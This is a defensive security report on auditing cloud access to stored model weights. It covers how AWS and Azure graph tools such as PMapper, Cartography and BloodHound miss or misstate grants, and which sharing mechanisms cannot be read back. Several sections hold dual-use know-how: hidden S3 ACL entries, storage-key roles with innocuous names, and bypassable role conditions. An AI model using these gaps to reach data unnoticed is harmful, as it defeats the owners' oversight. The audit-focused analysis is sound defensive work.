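| Combines permissions from several policies | Yes | No | No | Yes |
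| Respects limits on which resources a policy covers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Checks whether a service can use the role | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Finds routes with several steps | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Applies a deny from a separate policy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Applies service control policies | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evaluates conditions automatically | No | No | No | No |
| Routes supported | 22 | 14 | 19 | 21 |

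Pacu supported almost as many routes as PMapper but ignored limits on resources, so it would also report routes that AWS would block. AWSPX handled several of the rules better but supported fewer routes. PMapper and Pacu together covered 28 of the 31 routes, and none of the four tools supported the other three.

Bishop Fox considered conditions the hardest part of policy evaluation for a tool outside AWS. Its tests include one role whose permission works only if the credentials date from after the start of 2020, which is always true, and another whose permission works only if they date from before then, which is never true. PMapper let users supply condition values by hand for some queries but did not fully evaluate conditions in its built-in search for privilege escalation.

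The scores are not detection rates for real environments. The routes were ones Bishop Fox's researcher knew about, and the researcher had originally believed there were only 21. The comparison also credited PMapper with support for service control policies, although the environment had no test cases for them.

PMapper's later corrections justify some caution about its good marks in the comparison. It scored "Yes" for service control policies before version 1.1.4, in which NCC Group added them to the check for whether a principal is an administrator. It also scored "Yes" for denies before the correction to group policies in version 1.1.5. Version 1.1.4 also fixed routes through updates to CloudFormation stacks, one of the three kinds of route that no tool had supported.

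The larger change since 2021 is in how tools treat conditions. AWSHound now includes them on its edges, and Neph can pass them to its simulator. Neither company's announcement gives a score on Bishop Fox's test cases, so it is unclear whether the newer tools are more accurate overall.

PMapper's coverage of resource-based policies is also narrow. It gets role trust policies with the identity data, but beyond those it caches policies only for the four services that Steringer announced. Version 1.1.3 added secrets to one ready-made query. Lambda is not among the four services, so PMapper can miss access that only a function's policy grants. Steringer's list of supported limits omits resource control policies, so PMapper can also show access that one of them would block.

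### Cartography's narrower calculation

SpecterOps praises Cartography for answering questions that span several platforms, but says it records relationships without evaluating whether the permissions authorize the action. Cartography's documentation supports only part of this criticism.

Cartography's *Permissions Mapping* describes the configuration file that defines the tool's permission edges. Each entry names a resource type, one or more permissions and a label for the edge. The S3 entry maps s3:GetObject on a bucket to an edge called CAN_READ. An entry for DynamoDB, a database service, maps four permissions to a single CAN_QUERY edge. Cartography draws an edge if the principal has any one of the listed permissions.

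This evaluates only part of authorization, roughly I in the formula. For each policy statement, Cartography stores the effect (allow or deny), the actions, any excluded actions and the resources, which is enough to work out many identity-based permissions. The documented statement fields do not include conditions, and the mapping starts from the principal's own policies, with no step for boundaries, organization-level limits or bucket policies.

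The omissions cause both false and missing edges. A CAN_READ edge based on the principal's own policy will be false if a boundary blocks S3, and the edge will be missing if a bucket policy alone grants access.

An entry matches when a principal has any one of its permissions, so it can't require two permissions together. CAN_READ therefore overstates a principal's access to Quillfen's encrypted weights if the principal can read the bucket but can't use the key. Quillfen could add a separate entry for decryption and search for principals with both edges, but those edges would still reflect only identity policies.

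Cartography uses a similar file for Google Cloud. Its *GCP Schema* lists edges for reading, writing to and deleting from storage buckets. The schema defines these edges as links from principals with "appropriate permissions", which makes it unclear whether the tool considers conditions on a grant.

SpecterOps is right if "authorize" refers to AWS's final decision, but overstates the case if it means that Cartography checks no permissions at all. An analyst can treat a CAN_READ edge in AWS as evidence that a principal's own policies permit reading, but would still need to check the remaining policies before concluding that the principal can open the bucket.

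## Can every grant in AWS be read back?

Even a perfect evaluator can combine only the grants that a collector has read. AWS stores grants in many places, and Grzelak's August 2026 audit tested whether AWS APIs return them. Grzelak had created every share in the test account, so an empty response meant that the call had failed to return a real grant. The audit covers only the sharing methods Grzelak knew about, and it doesn't measure how often companies use each one.

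Grzelak's seven groups reflect which object carries the permission, where that object lives and who can read it.

| Group | Example | Call that reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Role trust policies | A role that a vendor's account may assume | GetAccountAuthorizationDetails |
| Resource-based policies | A bucket policy | A different call for each service, such as GetBucketPolicy |
| Resource Access Manager shares | A file system volume shared with another account | GetResourceShares, followed by several calls for the details |
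| Lists of account numbers | A machine image shared with another account | DescribeImageAttribute for each image; other calls for snapshots |
| Grants outside IAM | A grant on an encryption key | ListGrants for each key; GetBucketAcl for each bucket; no AWS call for Kafka's own rules |
| Configuration that grants access | A list of accounts that may connect to a private network service | No common call, and often only one side of the connection is readable |
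| Credentials and copies | An access key given to a vendor | ListServiceSpecificCredentials for some credentials; no call shows who holds a key |

Role trust policies are the easiest to collect, because AWS returns them with the rest of the identity data, but they still take work to interpret. Grzelak found thousands of roles in a single account, and a search for unfamiliar account numbers would have missed some of the outsiders those roles trust. For example, if a role trusts GitHub Actions, a service that runs build jobs, the only account number in the trust policy is the owner's.

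Grants outside trust policies vary in how hard they are to find. AWS returns the policy on a container registry in one call, but a collector may never make that call. AWS lists the grants on an encryption key only when the caller names the key, so a collector must first find every key. If another account has its own access point to a bucket, no call lets the bucket's owner read the access point's policy.

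### Policies that cover a whole account

Amazon's Elastic Container Registry (ECR) stores container images, which package a program with the files it needs. An image built to serve a model may include the weights. Each repository of images can have its own policy, but ECR also has one registry policy per account in each region. Grzelak set a registry policy and then requested a repository's policy, but ECR returned an error because that repository had no policy of its own. A collector could get the same error from every repository and miss the access that the registry policy grants. AWS has a separate call, *GetRegistryPolicy*, that returns the registry policy.

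Until December 2024, a collector lost little by skipping that call. The registry policy covered only three actions: replicating images into the registry, importing them from elsewhere and creating repositories. None of these let an outsider download an image. AWS's *Amazon ECR expands registry policy to all ECR actions* (2024) announced a second version that supports every action on every repository. According to AWS's *Private registry permissions in Amazon ECR* (2025), that version is the default, and ECR enforces it on every request. Registries on the first version still enforce only the original three actions, so a collector must also read the version setting. A tool written before the change that ignores registry policies may now miss access to every image in an account.

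Other services also keep policies above the individual resource. CloudWatch Logs allows ten per account, and the Glue Data Catalog, which describes a customer's tables of data, has one for the whole catalog. If the customer encrypts the catalog's metadata, a caller needs permission on the encryption key as well as permission to call the API to read the catalog's policy, according to AWS's *GetResourcePolicies*.

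Some credentials are similarly easy to read but easy to forget. AWS can issue a long-lived secret that works for a single service, such as an API key for Bedrock. One call lists these secrets for all users, but the caller has to name the service. In the test account, Grzelak found two forgotten secrets, a nine-month-old Bedrock key and a credential for Keyspaces, a database service. Both were active and had no expiry date. A check limited to Bedrock would have missed the Keyspaces credential.

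### Resource Access Manager

Resource Access Manager (RAM) lets a customer share resources without editing a policy on each one. The customer creates a resource share, which AWS describes as a list of resources, a list of principals and a managed permission for each type of resource. The managed permission sets which actions the principals may perform. By default, a new share can include accounts outside the owner's organization.

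Many of the resources that RAM can share are parts of networks, but some hold data. Customers can share FSx for OpenZFS file storage volumes, which other accounts can then replicate, Aurora database clusters, which they can clone, and certain backup vaults, from which they can restore. Customers can also share Bedrock custom models, but only within their own organization. Quillfen therefore couldn't use RAM to share one with its outside vendor, which limits the earlier concern about those models.

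When an owner shares a resource whose type has no policy of its own, nothing on the resource changes. RAM has a call that should reveal the share by returning a policy for each shared resource. Grzelak ran it on every type shared from the test account and got four kinds of result.

| Answer | Resource types that produced it |
|---|---|
| A full policy | Sixteen types, including subnets and security groups |
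| An empty document, "{}" | Bedrock custom models, AppSync APIs, App Mesh meshes and CodeConnections |
| An empty list | Aurora clusters, transit gateways, multicast domains, prefix lists and three types of network firewall resource |
| An error from the service that owns the resource | SageMaker model cards, among others |

All of these resources were shared, but only the first answer shows it. A collector could easily read any of the other three as "not shared".

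AWS's documentation conflicts with part of this result. It lists Aurora clusters, transit gateways, multicast domains and prefix lists among the types for which RAM generates a policy that the owner can view, but Grzelak got an empty list for all four. Two other possible causes need to be ruled out before treating this as a fault in RAM. According to AWS's *GetResourcePolicies*, the reference page for the RAM call of that name, the call can return an empty page when more results remain. Grzelak also found that the generated policy exists only while a principal is associated with the share, and a pending invitation doesn't count. A repeat of the test would therefore need to fetch every page and use a share that someone has already accepted.

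A pending invitation isn't access, so it's correct to leave the edge out of the graph. But the outsider can accept the invitation later and gain access without the owner changing anything.

The safer method is to start from the shares. A collector lists them, requests the principals and resources of each, and fetches the permissions. Grzelak counts six reads per region. The version of each permission also matters, because existing shares keep their old version when AWS issues a new one. Two shares with the same permission can therefore allow different actions.

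RAM can list the resources an owner has shared with a particular principal, but using this shortcut would add false edges. When Grzelak queried a role that didn't exist, RAM returned 49 resources, the same list as for the role's whole account. Six of them were shared only with one user in that account, so no role could have reached them.

RAM's label for external access can also be wrong. When a customer puts a sharing policy on certain resources, RAM creates a matching share. It marks the access as internal if the policy requires membership of an organization, without checking that the organization is the customer's. A collector should compare the organization ID in the policy with the customer's own.

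Sharing a resource with an organization can also grant access within the account that owns it. Suppose Quillfen shares a file system volume in its weights account with the whole organization. RAM writes a policy that admits everyone, on the condition that the caller belongs to the organization. Principals in other accounts still need permission from their own administrators. Principals in the weights account get the shared permissions immediately, even if their own policies and boundaries don't mention those permissions. AWS documents this behavior, but a collector that looked only for cross-account access would miss all these edges.

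### Reading one resource at a time

RAM gives owners a central list, but for sharing through resource-based policies, AWS acknowledges that an owner can find the accounts with access only by examining each resource. The collector also needs different code for different services. In Bedrock, for example, the identifier of a knowledge base (a collection of documents that a model can search) begins with the service name "bedrock", but its policy is available only through a separate API, bedrock-agent. Grzelak's request to the bedrock API returned an error, which an engineer could notice in the log.

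Even when the call works, the response may need interpretation. Every encryption key has a policy, so the existence of a policy doesn't indicate whether the key is shared. Signer, a service for signing code, returns a list of permissions that a program has to convert before it can evaluate them as a policy. Each vault in Glacier, AWS's archive storage, has two policies that need separate reads. AWS Backup accepts a vault policy that names a principal outside the organization but allows copies only between accounts in the same organization. A graph built from that policy alone would show a copying route that can't work.

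List calls can omit the field that shows who has access. Grzelak shared a snapshot from Redshift Serverless, a data warehouse service, with another account. The call that fetches one snapshot showed which account could restore it, but the call that lists all snapshots omitted that field for every snapshot. A collector would have to fetch each snapshot individually to find the share, because the list doesn't indicate that any snapshot is shared.

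Machine images and most snapshots have no policy. The owner shares one by adding account numbers to a field, which doesn't support conditions or denies. For a machine image, only the owner can read this field. AWS lets an owner search for images shared with a named account, but that search skips images shared with an organization or part of one. To find every share, a collector has to list the account's images and query each one separately.

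The list can include organizations other than the owner's. Grzelak entered the identifier of an unrelated organization, and AWS accepted it. If an administrator removes an account from the list but an organization entry still covers it, the account keeps its access.

To use an encrypted disk snapshot shared from another account, an account also needs permission to use the encryption key. AWS doesn't allow sharing if the snapshot uses the default encryption key for disks. If the customer manages the key, AWS allows sharing even when the key policy doesn't give the other account access. A graph based only on the snapshot's list of accounts could then contain a false edge. A graph based on both the list and the key policy could omit a real edge, because permission to use the key may come from a grant.

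A defender also can't tell from individual snapshots whether AWS will share the next one. An administrator can set a schedule in Data Lifecycle Manager that creates snapshots and shares each one with other accounts. Deleting one share leaves the schedule running, so the defender has to check the schedule itself.

### Grants on encryption keys

AWS's *Examining grants* describes a grant in the Key Management Service (KMS) as an alternative to the key policy. A grant names a principal and the operations it may perform with the key. Grzelak compared a key's policy before and after creating a grant for a role in another account and found no difference. A collector that read only key policies would not detect that the other account could now decrypt data with the key.

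According to AWS's *Viewing grants*, the call that lists grants requires the caller to specify a key, so it can't list grants across an account. A customer-managed key can have up to 50,000 grants. Many are routine, because AWS creates a grant when a customer attaches an encrypted disk to a virtual machine. A defender looking for outsiders therefore has to pick out a few unusual grants from the ordinary ones.

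Most grants store the recipient in the GranteePrincipal field, but AWS's documentation also shows grants to AWS services that use GranteeServicePrincipal instead. A collector that looked only for GranteePrincipal would read these grants without finding their recipients.

A grant's retiring principal is an identity that may cancel the grant later, and the key's owner can choose one in another account. Grzelak found that the other account can then list the grants it may cancel, including the key's identifier and the name of the role that received the grant, even if it has no permission on the key. When Grzelak made the same request from the owner's account, AWS refused. According to AWS's *ListRetirableGrants*, this is because AWS checks whether the caller has permission to ask about that retiring principal and doesn't check access to the keys.

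AWS's own examples suggest that an owner can audit what such a list contains, although Grzelak concludes otherwise. The ordinary list of grants on a key includes the retiring principal, so an owner can go through every key and collect the grants that name the outside account, though this is tedious. The gap exposes names and lets an outsider cancel a grant, but it doesn't give access to the weights, because the retiring principal gains no right to decrypt anything.

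### A bucket grant that the read call hides

Access control lists on S3 buckets are older than most of AWS's other ways of sharing, and buckets that still use them can be hard to audit. An entry for another account identifies it by a long string called a canonical user ID instead of the account number. AWS has no call that converts this ID into an account number, although Access Analyzer can identify the account. An entry can also grant access to a predefined group called AuthenticatedUsers, which includes every principal in any AWS account, not just the owner's.

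Grzelak gave that group read access to a bucket and then turned on a setting that makes S3 ignore public access control lists. One second later, GetBucketAcl no longer returned the entry, although nobody had changed the list. When Grzelak turned the setting off, the entry came back. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* confirms that the call returns the permissions S3 is enforcing, which may differ from the list attached to the bucket. AWS also says that removing the setting makes a bucket with such an entry public again.

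While the setting is on, the hidden entry gives nobody access, so a graph without the edge is accurate, but it understates what could happen next. A principal who can change the setting could open the bucket to every AWS account with that one change, without editing any policy or list. An analyst who relied on GetBucketAcl would see nothing unusual beforehand.

CloudTrail records the original change to the list, if the customer's logs go back far enough. The problem mainly concerns older buckets. AWS's *ACCT.08 Prevent public access to private Amazon S3 buckets* gives April 28, 2023 as the date from which new buckets block public access by default. New buckets also have access control lists turned off. For an older bucket, an administrator can choose the Bucket Owner Enforced ownership setting, which AWS says prevents access from other accounts through these lists. According to AWS's *GetBucketAcl*,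 the call then returns only the owner's full control.

Blocking public access isn't a substitute for that setting, because S3 treats an access control list as public only if it grants access to one of two predefined groups. An entry for a specific outside account therefore remains in force and visible.

Individual files in a bucket can also have access control lists, and no API call finds every file whose list names an outsider. The owner can find these files by including the lists in an S3 Inventory report, a scheduled listing of a bucket's contents. A collector limited to ordinary configuration calls won't get this information.

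### Access points in someone else's account

Each access point, or separate entrance to a bucket, has its own policy. Let A be true if that policy allows a request and, as before, let Q be true if the bucket policy allows it. A request through the access point succeeds only if both A and Q are true.

A bucket's owner can delegate access control to the bucket's access points. An example bucket policy in AWS's *Configuring IAM policies for using access points* allows anyone to perform any action if the request comes through an access point in a specified account. The policy names no users or roles. For those requests Q is always true, so the result depends entirely on A. AWS recommends this arrangement when nobody needs to use the bucket directly, so a collector is likely to encounter it in carefully managed accounts.

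If the access points belong to the bucket's owner, a collector can list them and read each policy. SpecterOps doesn't include access point policies among the items that AWSHound requests for a bucket, but another module could collect them. According to AWS's *ListAccessPoints*, the list includes only access points attached to buckets by default, so the module would have to request all access points to include those attached to FSx volumes.

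The bucket owner can't read back every grant when the access points belong to another account. Suppose Quillfen's bucket policy admits requests through any access point in the vendor's account. The list call requires the number of the account that owns the access points. The call that reads an access point's policy doesn't work across accounts, according to AWS's *Access points naming rules, restrictions, and limitations*. Quillfen can see that it has delegated access decisions to the vendor, but it can't read the vendor's access point policies. The vendor can also change those policies without changing anything in Quillfen's account.

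Block Public Access won't prevent this, because S3 doesn't treat a policy as public if it is limited to one fixed account. Quillfen can prevent it with its own bucket policy, because creating an access point gives the vendor no access until that policy permits it. If the bucket policy names the vendor's testing role and the actions it needs, the vendor's access point can narrow that access but can't extend it to anyone else.

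### What more collectors could fix

People who build collectors see most of these gaps as modules still to be written, and they are mostly right. AWS has API calls that return registry policies, RAM shares, machine images and an account's own access points. AWSHound already requests grants on keys and access control lists on buckets, and Plerion's product reads four of Grzelak's seven groups. A program can read even the Kafka rules that AWS's APIs don't return if it connects to each cluster as a client. Grzelak's statement that some permissions "have no reader" is too strong if it includes these.

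The extra modules would increase the number of requests. If an organization had 500 accounts with 20 encryption keys each, listing the grants would take at least 10,000 requests. But a team interested in one set of weights could start with the keys that protect them.

Even when a grant can be read, it may be left out of a calculation of effective permissions. According to Plerion's *Entitlements analyzer coverage*, another of the company's tools, which works out what principals can do, doesn't support resource-based policies, service control policies or permissions to read individual files in S3. One of a company's products can therefore find a bucket grant that another ignores.

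More collectors won't help with records in someone else's account, such as the policy on an access point there. If a replication rule on Quillfen's bucket copied its files to a bucket in another account, Quillfen could read the rule but not the destination bucket's policy. Once another account owns a copy, only that account's administrators can see or control who reads it. The same is true of a permission that an outsider has passed on through Lake Formation. A hidden entry in an access control list does belong to the bucket's owner, but no collector can get it from GetBucketAcl while the setting hides it.

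Quillfen can withdraw its delegation to an access point at any time, even without knowing who uses it. It can also delete a replication rule, but this won't recover the files already copied. Quillfen therefore has to guard against copying before the grant is made, for example with an organization-level limit on sharing.

### What a complete list would contain

In *SEC03-BP07 Analyze public and cross-account access*, AWS advises customers to know which of their resources are shared and with whom, and treats the lack of an inventory as a common mistake. To follow that advice fully, a customer would need a list of every kind of grant and the API call that reads it. AWS publishes several partial lists but no complete one.

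Access Analyzer's list covers only the resource types the tool supports. It still lacks machine images, despite a past request for AWS to add them in the documentation of Endgame, a security testing tool.

RAM's list of shareable resources covers only sharing through RAM, and it changes quickly. AWS added CloudHSM backups on June 28, 2024, then Bedrock custom models, load balancer trust stores and backup vaults by August 7. A collector using a copy of the list made just before June 28 would have been missing four resource types within six weeks.

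AWS also publishes a catalog of the actions that each service supports, but its labels aren't reliable enough to identify every sharing action. For example, AWS labels the RAM action that moves all shares to a new permission only as "Write", although it can change what outsiders may do. The catalog also includes some actions that have no working call. Grzelak found published actions for reading a policy in AppRegistry, a service for cataloging applications, but no operation that performs the read.

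A useful list would include the read call for each type of grant, whether that call covers an account, a region or a single resource, the permissions the collector needs, and what an empty response means. Each entry would also need a date and version. The entry for the ECR registry policy, for example, should show that the policy's scope grew in December 2024 and that older registries may still use the first version.

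AWS is best placed to write the list, because outsiders can't be sure they have found every mechanism. Outsiders can still check it regularly with Grzelak's method, which is to create one share of each kind, run the listed call and see whether the share appears. That would catch errors such as the one on AWS's page about auditing shared data catalogs, which has directed readers to a nonexistent operation since 2022. If the owner has no call to read a grant, the list should include that fact and the setting that blocks the grant.

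## Does control-plane enumeration show who can read stored data?

A collector that read every grant in Grzelak's inventory would still miss some people who can open a stored file. Cloud providers let anyone with the right key or signed link reach data. Databases, clusters and file systems also have their own permissions, outside the policies that collectors usually read. Azure is the clearest case, because AzureHound requests a customer's storage accounts but BloodHound leaves them out of the graph.

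### Azure storage in BloodHound

An Azure storage account keeps files, which Azure calls blobs, in containers. As of October 26, 2026, SpecterOps listed 21 node types for Azure, including virtual machines, key vaults and container registries, but none for storage. None of the 47 Azure edge types it listed represents access to a storage account.

SpecterOps' description of what AzureHound collects leaves out storage accounts, but its inventory of API calls includes them. A team that checked only the inventory could wrongly conclude that the graph covers Azure storage.

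BloodHound does model access to some stored data, with edges for reading the keys, secrets and certificates in an Azure key vault. AzureHound can collect a vault's access policies without reading the vault's contents, because the control plane returns the policies with the vault's other properties. The storage edges are therefore missing because BloodHound's coverage is incomplete, not because it excludes access to data as a rule.

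Later releases in 2026 don't appear to have closed this gap. SpecterOps' *Release Summary* (2026), which runs to November 16, announces no collection, node or edge for Azure storage. It gives only headlines, but SpecterOps does announce new Azure node types, such as one in March for federated identity credentials, which let an outside identity provider sign in as an application without a password. Most new coverage since May concerns GitHub, the identity service Okta and Active Directory, Microsoft's directory for company networks.

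AWS storage has better support. AWSHound has nodes for buckets and individual files, and edges for reading and writing buckets, but it lists at most 1,000 files per bucket. Lagonsin (2026), in *SpecterOps adds AWS & Entra Agent ID to BloodHound*, reports that customers of the enterprise edition can now put AWS data stores in protected zones. Quillfen could put its weights bucket in such a zone, but not the storage account that holds the second copy.

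Every storage account belongs to a resource group, a set of resources that administrators manage together, and BloodHound does have nodes for resource groups. An intruder who becomes a Contributor or Owner of a group can get the keys to its storage accounts. An analyst who knows which group holds the weights can therefore still search for routes to that group and add the last step, from the group to the storage keys, by hand.

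This method misses narrower grants. If an administrator gives someone access to the storage account alone, or assigns a role that only allows reading blobs, BloodHound has no edge for it. So even if a search finds no path to the resource group, someone may still be able to read the weights.

A team can add storage without waiting for SpecterOps, because OpenGraph, the extension mechanism that AWSHound uses, lets outside developers define new nodes and edges. But the developer would need to know which Azure roles give access to stored data, and the role names don't reliably show this.

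### What role names leave out

An Azure role definition contains four lists. "Actions" names the control-plane operations that the role allows, and "NotActions" removes some of them. "DataActions" and "NotDataActions" do the same for the data plane:

control-plane permissions = Actions − NotActions

data-plane permissions = DataActions − NotDataActions

Someone looking for access to blobs might check only the second line. That would miss a control-plane permission that lists a storage account's keys, because those keys open all the data in the account. The full test for one role is closer to this:

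can read blobs = (data-plane permissions include reading blobs) or (control-plane permissions include listing keys, and the account accepts keys)

*Modern Adventures in Azure Privilege Escalation*, published in September 2026 by the security-testing company NetSPI, reports that Azure had 897 built-in roles and 22,018 permissions as of June. It found that 22 of those roles can list storage account keys.

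| | Roles that can list storage account keys |
|---|---|
| BloodHound has an edge named after the role | Owner, Contributor, Avere Contributor, Logic App Contributor, Virtual Machine Contributor |
| The name mentions storage or data | Storage Account Contributor, Storage Account Key Operator Service Role, Reader and Data Access, Azure Red Hat OpenShift File Storage Operator |
| Neither | Log Analytics Contributor, Azure AI Administrator, VM Restore Operator, DevTest Labs User, App Compliance Automation Administrator, Disk Snapshot Contributor, two migration roles for SQL databases (SqlVM and SqlMI), three Azure Migrate roles (Owner, Execute Expert, Decide and Plan Expert), two Azure Red Hat OpenShift roles (Service Operator, Image Registry Operator) |

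Role names are more misleading when a role is assigned over a broad scope. If Quillfen makes an engineer a Log Analytics Contributor for a whole subscription so that they can manage logs, the engineer can also get the keys to every storage account in it, including the one with the weights.

Even where BloodHound has an edge for a role, the documentation for that edge may not mention storage. SpecterOps' *AZContributor* explains what a Contributor can do to key vaults, automation accounts and virtual machines, but not to storage accounts. It also notes that AzureHound doesn't collect the exceptions to the role.

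Storage keys can give access to more than the files in the account. In Azure's Machine Learning service, according to NetSPI, someone with the keys to a supporting storage account can take control of notebooks and managed identities, which Azure supplies to machines and services. If Quillfen trained models there, the missing storage node could hide routes that pass through the storage account as well as routes that end there.

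Custom roles, which customers define themselves, are another problem. According to SpecterOps' inventory, AzureHound requests role assignments from Azure Resource Manager but not role definitions. (It does request the definitions of Entra ID roles, which cover the directory and not storage.) An assignment identifies the role but doesn't list its permissions. A tool can recognize a built-in role from its identifier, which is the same for every customer. Eleven of BloodHound's edges appear to be named after built-in roles, which suggests that it recognizes roles this way.

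This approach can't work for custom roles. Suppose Quillfen defines a role called "Billing Viewer" and someone adds permission to read blobs. AzureHound could record who holds the role, but none of the calls in its inventory would return the permission.

Built-in roles can change too. In May 2026 Microsoft added the Anyscale Platform Administrator Role for people who run Anyscale's computing platform. NetSPI found that the role let its holder assign any role, including Owner, to anyone. NetSPI reported this on June 8, and Microsoft, which had already received a report of the same problem, removed the permission later that month. The removal made every existing assignment of the role less powerful, although no customer had edited one. A collector with a fixed table of dangerous roles would probably have missed this role in May, and a table updated in early June to include it would have been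 wrong by July.

NetSPI recommends starting from dangerous permissions and finding the roles that contain them. To do this, it uses an undocumented version of an Azure API that returns every built-in or custom role with a given control-plane permission. SpecterOps avoided relying on undocumented behavior when it chose AzureHound's Microsoft Graph permissions, and the same caution makes sense here. A team can instead download the role definitions through the documented API and subtract the permissions each role excludes, as NetSPI did originally. AzureHound could do the same with one more read permission.

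### Roles with conditions

Some Azure roles and role assignments carry a condition that limits what the holder can do. A typical condition has this form:

allowed by the condition = (not M) or E

M is true if the condition covers this kind of request, and E is a test on the request or the resource. A covered request passes only if E is true, and any other request passes automatically.

NetSPI's example is the Key Vault Data Access Administrator role. Its holder can assign roles to other principals, but only roles from a list of key vault roles, so they can give someone access to a key vault but can't make anyone an Owner.

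A tool that ignored the condition would show a route to full control of everything in scope. NetSPI found 28 built-in roles that can assign roles, and only four had no condition: Owner, User Access Administrator, Role Based Access Control Administrator and, until Microsoft changed it, the Anyscale role. Such a tool would make the other 24 look as powerful as these four.

Some conditions can be bypassed. When an administrator assigns a privileged role in Azure's web portal, Microsoft recommends a condition that stops the holder from assigning the three well-known administrator roles. NetSPI found that this doesn't reliably restrict an Owner, who can create a custom role with equivalent powers that the condition doesn't cover. Microsoft closed NetSPI's report, saying the behavior was by design. A condition that lists the roles someone may assign, like the key vault condition, is harder to bypass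 than one that lists forbidden roles.

Conditions can also restrict which blobs someone reads. Microsoft gives examples based on a blob's tags or path, the time of the request, and whether it arrives over a private link. In another example, Microsoft lets users read a blob only if its "Project" tag has the value "Cascade". For this to work, an administrator must add the condition to every assignment that lets the user read blobs, because one unrestricted assignment is enough to grant access:

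can read = (A₁ and C₁) or (A₂ and C₂) or ...

Each A is true if an assignment covers reading the blob, and each C is true if that assignment's condition is met or it has no condition.

Suppose Quillfen's customer support program can read any blob in the Azure storage account that is tagged as a public document. A graph that ignored this condition would contain a false edge from the program to the weights. To rule out the edge, a collector would need the weight files' tags, but AzureHound lists containers and not the blobs inside them. The condition would stay unknown, like the network conditions that AWSHound can't resolve.

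Path conditions are also hard to evaluate in storage accounts that organize files into real directories, because a user may be able to rename a file to bring it under an allowed path. For this reason, Microsoft's *Security considerations for Azure role assignment conditions in Azure Blob Storage* advises administrators to restrict permission to move blobs as well. An evaluator that compared only the file's current path with the condition could miss access that a user could gain by renaming the file.

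Azure doesn't apply these conditions when someone uses an account key, a link signed with an account key, or a permission stored on a file or directory. If the support program's role could also list the account's keys, its tag condition would not protect the weights, and the edge that looked false would represent real access.

### Keys and signed links

An account key works for anyone who has a copy. A signed link also works for anyone who has it, but its signature allows only particular requests for a limited time. In Azure, the signed part is called a shared access signature (SAS), and in S3 the whole link is called a presigned URL. Google Cloud Storage has signed URLs as well as HMAC keys, each made up of an identifier and a secret that programs use to sign requests.

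| Credential | What the provider records when someone obtains it | Can an API list the outstanding ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure account key | The request to list the keys, in Azure's activity log | It returns the keys but not who has copies |
| Azure SAS signed with an account key | Nothing, because a program can create it without contacting Azure | No |
| Azure user delegation SAS | At most the request for the signing key, if the customer logs such requests | No |
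| S3 presigned URL | Nothing, because a program creates it from AWS credentials it already has | No |
| Google HMAC key | The creation of the key, for a service account | Yes for service accounts, but not for keys tied to a person's account |
| Google signed URL | Nothing if a program signs it locally; a signing request if it uses Google's signing API | No |

For most of these credentials, the provider has no list that a collector could request. Adding modules to the collector wouldn't help, because a link that a program generates on its own machine doesn't appear in the provider's records until someone uses it. The main exception is HMAC keys for service accounts, which Google does list.

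A graph can still show who can obtain a key or sign a link. Principals with permission to list keys can obtain an Azure account key. An S3 link works with the signer's own permissions, so only principals who can already read the file can sign a working link to it. If an edge shows that someone can read Quillfen's weights, they can therefore also give an outsider temporary access without changing a policy.

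Permission to obtain a key is not the same as having one. Let L(s) be the set of principals who could list an account's keys at time s, and let r be the last time the owner replaced the keys. Then:

possible holders now = everyone in L(s) at any time s from r until now, plus anyone they gave a copy

A collector's snapshot contains only L(now). If a Quillfen contractor copied the key in March and lost the role in April, a run in May would show no access, but the key would still work. If Quillfen kept the activity log, it could show that the contractor requested the keys. Replacing the keys would cut off the contractor and invalidate every SAS signed with the old ones.

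An Azure user delegation SAS is easier to control because it depends on the signer's role, and Azure still applies the role's conditions to it. A customer can also disable a storage account's shared keys, which blocks any SAS signed with them.

Other services have credentials that raise the same problem. Grzelak lists database passwords, certificates for connected devices and the private keys that sign links for CloudFront, AWS's content delivery service. None of them appears in a resource-based policy, a trust policy or an Access Analyzer finding. The best evidence that someone has used one to read data is usually a data-plane access log, which the customer may have to enable.

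### Lake Formation

Even when every credential has a known owner, a service may read data on someone else's behalf. AWS Lake Formation does this for files that customers query as database tables. Access works in four steps:

1. The owner registers a bucket and gives Lake Formation a role that can read it.
2. The owner grants an outside account permission to read a table whose data is in the bucket.
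3. Someone in the outside account queries the table through Athena, AWS's service for querying stored files.
4. Lake Formation checks its own list of permissions. If the list allows the query, Lake Formation gives Athena temporary credentials for the registered role, and Athena reads the files.

This is how the role in Grzelak's test got a file's contents through a query after AWS had refused a direct read. The role's only S3 permissions covered a bucket for its own query results.

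The owner's bucket didn't need a policy, because the registered role belonged to the owner's account and the role's own policy let it read the files. A graph built from the account's policies would correctly show that the registered role could access the bucket, but nothing in those policies would connect the outsider to it.

AWS keeps records that could supply the missing edge. A collector can request Lake Formation's list of permissions, and a grant to another account also creates a share in Resource Access Manager. CloudTrail records each time Lake Formation issues temporary credentials for the registered role. In Grzelak's test, those credentials lasted an hour and gave access only to the table's part of the bucket.

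Tag-based permissions are harder to map. An owner can grant access to everything with a certain Lake Formation tag, including tables created or tagged later. Tagging a table can therefore add an edge without any new grant, so a collector would have to reread the tags as well as the list of permissions.

This arrangement is a bigger concern for training data or evaluation results than for weights, because developers rarely store weights as tables. Other services besides Lake Formation also make their own access decisions. In Redshift, AWS's API shows which account receives shared data, but only a query inside the database shows which tables that account receives. OpenSearch, a search service, can have internal users and roles in addition to its AWS policy, and a collector can read those users and roles only by connecting to OpenSearch itself.

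### Kubernetes roles and service accounts

In Quillfen's training cluster, researchers' access to the weights depends on Kubernetes permissions as well as AWS's. Each program in a Kubernetes cluster runs under a service account, and Kubernetes roles determine who can start programs or read secrets. AWS's policies cover only the last step, in which a program exchanges its service account's token for temporary AWS credentials.

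AWSHound reads the cluster data stored in AWS, including the role of each group of machines, the AWS principals with access to the cluster, and Pod Identity associations, which are AWS records that link a service account to a role. The link can also be in the role's trust policy, which allows tokens from the cluster's identity issuer and specifies the service account in a condition. SpecterOps explains that AWSHound infers these links from the issuer, the trust policy and its conditions, without connecting to the Kubernetes API.

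Suppose the trust policy on Quillfen's training role names a service account called "trainer". AWSHound can infer that programs using "trainer" can assume the role, but it can't determine which researchers can start such a program. In Kubernetes, a user who can start programs in a namespace (a section of a cluster) can normally run them under any service account there. A researcher with no AWS permissions might therefore be able to read the weights, and the graph would have no edge showing this.

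The inference can also produce false edges. A trust policy may still name a service account that no longer exists in the cluster, or one that no program uses. AWSHound has no list of service accounts or running programs to check the policy against.

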